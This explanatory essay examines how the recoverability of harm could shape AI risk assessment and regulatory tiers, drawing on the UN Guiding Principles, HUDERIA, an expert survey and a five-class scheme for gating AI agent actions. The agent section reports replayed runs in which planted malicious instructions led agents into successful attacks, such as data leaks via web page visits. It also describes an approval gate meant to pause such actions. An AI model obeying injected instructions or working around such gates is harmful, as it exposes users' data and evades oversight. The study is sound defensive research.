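The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard of conduct for companies of every size, base the severity of a harm on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is mainly how many people it affects. Severity does not depend on probability. According to the UN guide to the principles, any one of the three alone can make a harm severe. A company could therefore treat a wrongful deportation as severe even though it affects only one person.

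Under Principle 24, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Suppose tenant-screening software wrongly flags two people. One has already lost a flat, and the other will lose one in ten days. The company should take the second case first, because a correction this week would still save that flat. A fast response would help the first person much less, because that loss is already permanent.

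The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, adapts this approach to AI. The organisation promotes human rights and is separate from the EU. A project team using HUDERIA lists the ways a system could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For each harm and each affected group, the team then considers four things:

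- scale;
- scope, which here includes how long the harm lasts;
- reversibility, meaning how far people could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and with how much effort;
- probability.

Rating each group separately is useful because the same mistake can be reversible for one person and permanent for another. If a benefits office wrongly stops payments for two months, a claimant with savings can wait for the missed payments, but one without savings may be evicted.

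HUDERIA also ranks responses to harm. A team should prefer to avoid a harm, then to mitigate it, then to restore the people affected, and should compensate them only when nothing else is possible or effective.

The method doesn't specify how to combine the four ratings. The Council of Europe says teams may use calculations, matrices or fixed rules, so a team could rate a harm as irreversible and then multiply that rating by a low probability. A team can also stop after the initial analysis if it finds the harms "insignificant or unlikely", so a rare permanent harm might never get a detailed assessment. When a team can't address everything at once, probability helps decide the order, whereas Principle 24 doesn't mention probability. Reversibility is therefore only one of the factors in HUDERIA, though a team that follows the method will at least have a written rating for it.

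According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page, the organisation's ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and supporting materials a year later, both as non-binding guidance.

### Classes for what an agent does

Waghmare and Sufi go further for AI agents, because in their scheme the recoverability rating decides what an agent may do. They sort each action an agent proposes into one of five classes:

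| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then report |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
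| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, for example after a disclosure | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action.

Each software tool starts in the class that fits its broadest possible effect. Rules can then lower the class for narrowly defined uses, such as previewing a change to a file without making it. If an action has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class, and an action that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. A gate then determines whether the agent has to stop. By default, it refers actions in R2 or above to a person and leaves those in R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

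An organisation can also lower the class of any action except a disclosure by saving a copy of the earlier state. It must declare what it will save, how it would restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The system has to confirm the copy before the agent acts, and if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class.

The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. This shows only that the software follows its rules, since the expected answers came from the same rules.

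A more informative test used 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and their gate would have paused all 29. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have paused 18. The gate needed only nine more approvals than the simpler rule across 1,209 harmless runs. However, all 11 extra catches depended on treating visits to web pages as possible data leaks. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18.

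The classifier doesn't make backups or check that a restoration works. Waghmare and Sufi had no evidence on whether the scheme reduces harm in real use, because they replayed old recordings and couldn't see what an agent would have done after a refusal.

### Permanence in a survey of 272 experts

Experts' rankings of AI risks depend on what the severity scale measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years.

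The scale described each level in ten areas of harm, but it graded reversibility only for the environment. Minor environmental damage that nature or people could reverse was at level 1, and irreversible damage to a habitat was at level 4. In the financial loss column, a $200 billion loss was catastrophic whether the economy recovered in a year or never did. The physical harm column counted deaths and injuries but didn't distinguish injuries that heal from permanent ones.

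Some other descriptions imply permanence. The top level for democracy includes "authoritarian lock-in", and deaths are permanent. One expert wrote that concentration of power creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". The experts may well have considered permanence, but we can't tell from the ratings how much it affected their scores.

The five highest-rated risks, which included concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44), had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Because these scores are so close, even a small adjustment for permanence could change their order, though the published figures don't show in which direction.

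The average can also hide rare extremes, but Saeri and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting the probability of catastrophe separately. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. A future survey could also ask, for each risk, how likely people would be to recover within, for example, ten years.

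### Four designs and four cases

A regulator could make recoverability affect an AI system's tier in at least four ways. The cases and figures below are the author's illustrations.

Suppose a regulator ranks severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ranks. Systems that score up to 6 go in tier 1, those that score 7 to 14 in tier 2, and the rest in tier 3, which has the strictest duties. It has four systems to classify:

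- *Benefit scoring.* Software scores claims for housing benefit. Wrong refusals are likely (4) and fairly severe (3). Claimants can appeal and receive arrears, so the regulator rates the harm as partly recoverable.
- *Hosted model.* A company offers a model with dangerous biological knowledge from its own servers. The model might help someone start an epidemic, which is very unlikely (1) but catastrophic (5) and irreversible.
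- *Published weights.* Another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Publication makes misuse more likely, but not by enough to leave the lowest probability rank.
- *Record-editing agent.* An agent updates a city's property records, which the city backs up every night. Mistakes are likely (4), minor (2) and recoverable.

The regulator could adopt any of these designs:

- *Raise the tier.* A system moves up one tier if its worst credible harm is irreversible.
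- *Recoverability first.* A system goes straight to tier 3 if it could realistically cause irreversible harm with a severity of 4 or 5. Only the remaining systems get a probability estimate.
- *Third axis.* The regulator multiplies the matrix score by 1 for recoverable harm, 2 for partly recoverable harm and 3 for irreversible harm. It also triples the cut-offs between tiers, to 18 and 42.
- *Tested recovery plan.* The tier stays the same, but the operator has to demonstrate recovery before using the system.

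| System | Matrix alone | Raise the tier | Recoverability first | Third axis | Can the operator demonstrate recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit scoring | 12, tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | 24, tier 2 | Yes, if appeals succeed in time |
| Hosted model | 5, tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | 15, tier 1 | It can withdraw the model but not undo an epidemic |
| Published weights | 5, tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | 15, tier 1 | No |
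| Record-editing agent | 8, tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | 8, tier 1 | Yes, if restoring keeps later edits |

Used alone, the matrix puts the two models that could contribute to an epidemic in the lowest tier, below the agent that sometimes misspells a street name.

Raising the tier improves on this, but it leaves all four systems in tier 2. The regulator could raise irreversible harms by two tiers, but then a trivial permanent harm would also rise two tiers. The double-counting objection also applies most strongly to this design, because an epidemic's rank of 5 may already reflect that deaths are permanent.

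*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to test language models for bias. It gives results triple weight in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, partly because biased decisions there can cause irreversible harm. Education and translation get double weight, and chatbots and news summaries get single weight. The scheme is easy to apply, but it judges permanence by field rather than by decision, so all recruitment tools get triple weight even though an employer can sometimes reopen a wrongly rejected application. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the groups involve subjective judgement and that users may need to change them.

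Scoring recoverability as a third axis is the most disappointing design. If the regulator triples both the top score and the cut-offs, an irreversible harm stays in the same tier and every other harm stays or drops, so the axis never raises a tier. If the regulator keeps the old cut-offs of 6 and 14 instead, both models reach tier 3, but so does the benefits software, with a score of 24. A regulator could avoid the problem by directly assigning a tier to each cell of a three-dimensional grid, with every catastrophic and irreversible cell in tier 3. That grid would work much like the design that judges recoverability first.

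Of the four designs, only judging recoverability first puts both models above the benefits software and the agent. It is also practical because people can use it without agreeing on the odds. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues differed most over the probability of catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments had produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, although they defined a catastrophe more strictly.

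The design needs the word "realistically", because almost any system could cause a death in some imaginable chain of events. The regulator would have to require a specific account of how the harm could happen, as OpenAI does when it asks for a plausible causal path.

Probability matters again once a system is in tier 3, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years (about 2 per cent a year) as "intolerable", and cite guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. A regulator could set a lower limit for irreversible catastrophes than for repairable ones, such as 0.1 per cent over five years instead of 1 per cent.

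However, even assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so every risk would fail both limits and the distinction would make no difference. Their estimates also cover whole fields of risk worldwide. A limit for one system would have to be far lower, and nobody has the data to show that a system meets it.

The tested recovery plan is the only design that distinguishes the hosted model from the published one, because only a company that hosts its model can withdraw it. Regulators should therefore ask whether the company can reverse the release, as well as whether anyone can reverse the harm.

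A rule with a recovery test must specify what happens to systems that fail it. When recovery is impossible, it would be better to require more evidence that the harm will be prevented, and approval from a more senior official, than to ban the system. A ban would exclude many useful systems, including diagnostic tools, because a patient who dies after a wrong diagnosis cannot be brought back. The regulator could then combine two of the designs, first judging recoverability to choose the tier, then using the recovery test to decide which duties apply within it.

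### Who has to prove that a harm is recoverable?

Any of these designs gives companies a reason to call their harms recoverable, much as "risk hacking" rewards a convenient estimate of probability. A company can do this without lying by choosing what counts as the harm. The benefits office could describe its mistakes as late payments, which it can correct in full, and leave out the evictions that late payments cause. The agent's operator could promise to restore the database without mentioning a house sale that went ahead based on a wrong entry.

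It therefore seems right to presume that a serious harm is irreversible until the operator shows otherwise. Waghmare and Sufi do this by putting unknown actions in R4, whereas Canada's questionnaire gives unknown answers the lowest score. But operators must be able to rebut the presumption, or it would treat all serious harms alike, as the EU AI Act's reversibility criterion does.

Waghmare and Sufi think a claim of recoverability should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. For a public system, an operator could state:

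- which people, records or property it could restore;
- who would do this, and whether they already have the authority;
- what information they would need, and where it is stored;
- how long recovery would take;
- when the claim would no longer hold, for example after an outsider has seen the data.

An operator can test whether it can recover from a failure much more easily than it can prove that a disaster is improbable, because it can stage a recovery whenever it likes. If 60 drills in a row succeed, the operator can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that recovery fails no more than about 5 per cent of the time, provided the drills resemble real failures.

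This doesn't help with harms that nobody can undo, and it costs money, so a small company might reasonably ask to share a test with others that use the same software. But the evidence is obtainable for the many systems whose harms can in principle be repaired.

### Recovery that exists on paper

Some tests by Waghmare and Sufi show how a documented way to undo something can fail. Git is a program that tracks versions of files, and the draft registry listed saving a set of changes in it as restorable. The documented undo command brought the files back, but if the user had been in the middle of combining two versions, the command erased Git's record of that unfinished work.

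In another test, an agent created a table in a database and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the other person's row. A check that compared the database with its earlier state would have reported a complete success.

When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab that had contained unsaved text in a simple form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the browsers themselves may not be the cause. Even so, a single recoverability rating for "close tab" would be wrong for some set-ups.

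Appeals can fail in a similar way. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. If 300 of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, 240 people get their money and 760 don't, although the law lets the office correct every mistake.

Applying the United Nations criteria in Principle 31 would reveal much of this. A complaints process should be known to the people it serves, have a clear timetable, keep people informed and help those who face barriers such as language, cost, distance or fear of reprisal. These criteria concern how a process works for people, which an official can't judge just by checking that an appeals form exists.

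A regulator could also measure how often errors are corrected in practice. For example, it could take a random sample of refused claims, have officers decide them again, and calculate what share of the wrong refusals the office had already corrected within six weeks. If the share were low, the regulator would treat the harm as hard to recover from, regardless of the formal rules on appeals.

Plans can also fail because nobody chooses to use them. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a takeover instead. A good drill therefore includes the decision to start recovery, made by the people who would have to make it at short notice.

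### Small harms that add up

Assessors usually rate one decision at a time, but recovery depends on how many mistakes need correcting at once. Suppose the benefits office can decide 500 appeals a month and receives 600. The backlog grows by 100 a month, and after 15 months a new appeal takes three months to decide. If landlords evict tenants after three months without rent, people who appeal from then on may lose their homes before the office corrects the mistake. The software's mistakes are no worse than on the first day, but many now cause permanent harm because the office can't correct them in time.

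The Council of Europe's HUDERIA suggests that teams ask whether a system could contribute to wider harm when it runs alongside others with a similar purpose. A person whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if twenty employers use the same software, there may be nowhere else to apply. HUDERIA puts this question under scope rather than reversibility, so a team could record the cumulative effect and still rate each rejection as reversible.

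*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* also points out that minor harms to individuals can become severe across a population, and that some harms appear only after a long delay. The delay makes recovery harder because early victims may miss their deadline to appeal before anyone notices the pattern.

An AI agent that reads a private file and then sends a message can leak the file, even though reading it changes nothing and sending a message may be routine. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats any action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible.

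A regulator could similarly set a volume at which an operator must reassess recoverability. The benefits office might have to do so whenever appeals exceed its capacity for three months in a row. That rule would have required a reassessment when the backlog reached 300 cases, long before the wait reached three months.

### The price of caution

Strict classes protect people only if someone has time to act on them. The gate asked for approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. The agent had completed its task in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of the 770 would have finished without an interruption. People who face so many requests might start approving them without reading them, although Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this.

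It is hard to ask for approval less often without missing attacks. A rule that required approval only for high-severity actions needed 1,087 approvals in the harmless runs, but it paused just 9 of the 29 attacks. Letting the agent add to a private file without approval, as long as a backup existed, removed only one approval from the harmless runs.

A regulator faces the same trade-off with fewer staff. If it can examine only 50 systems a year closely, and every system that sends emails counts as irreversible, a model with dangerous biological knowledge may have to wait behind hundreds of systems that send newsletters. The design that judges recoverability first limits this problem by requiring a severity of 4 or 5. That cut-off will leave out some permanent harms that matter a great deal to a few people, such as the exposure of one person's medical history. Other rules, such as privacy law,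 need to cover those harms.

Over-classification can also discourage the behaviour a regulator wants. If the hosted model and the published one get the same tier and duties, the company hosting its model gets no credit for being able to withdraw it. Lighter duties for operators that pass a recovery test would give companies a reason to keep backups, release models in stages and hire enough appeals staff.

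### When assessors disagree

Two careful people can give the same harm different recoverability ratings. In Waghmare and Sufi's review of agent tools, a reviewer's ratings of 148 tools matched the draft registry's about half the time, while 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable, but the reviewer put only two of the 148 in that class. The stricter ratings may not be correct, but the gap shows how much a rating can depend on the assessor's assumptions.

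A regulator can reduce disagreement between assessors by replacing one broad rating with several specific questions. Two assessors who disagree about whether a leak is "hard to reverse" can instead ask who has seen the data, whether those people can be identified, and whether a court could order them to delete it. They may still disagree, but they will know which question they disagree on. Saeri and colleagues had experts read each other's reasons before rating again, which can also remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions.

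The remaining questions will be partly factual and partly about values. A drill can settle whether the city can restore its property records within a day, but not whether back payment makes up for two months of hunger. Moral theories also differ on how much reversibility matters. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* describes it as central for utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, but minor for those who judge actions by whether they violate a right.

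Lawmakers would do better to specify in the rule whether money counts as recovery, for which harms, and how long a person can be expected to wait for it. If they left these questions to each assessor, similar systems would end up in different tiers.
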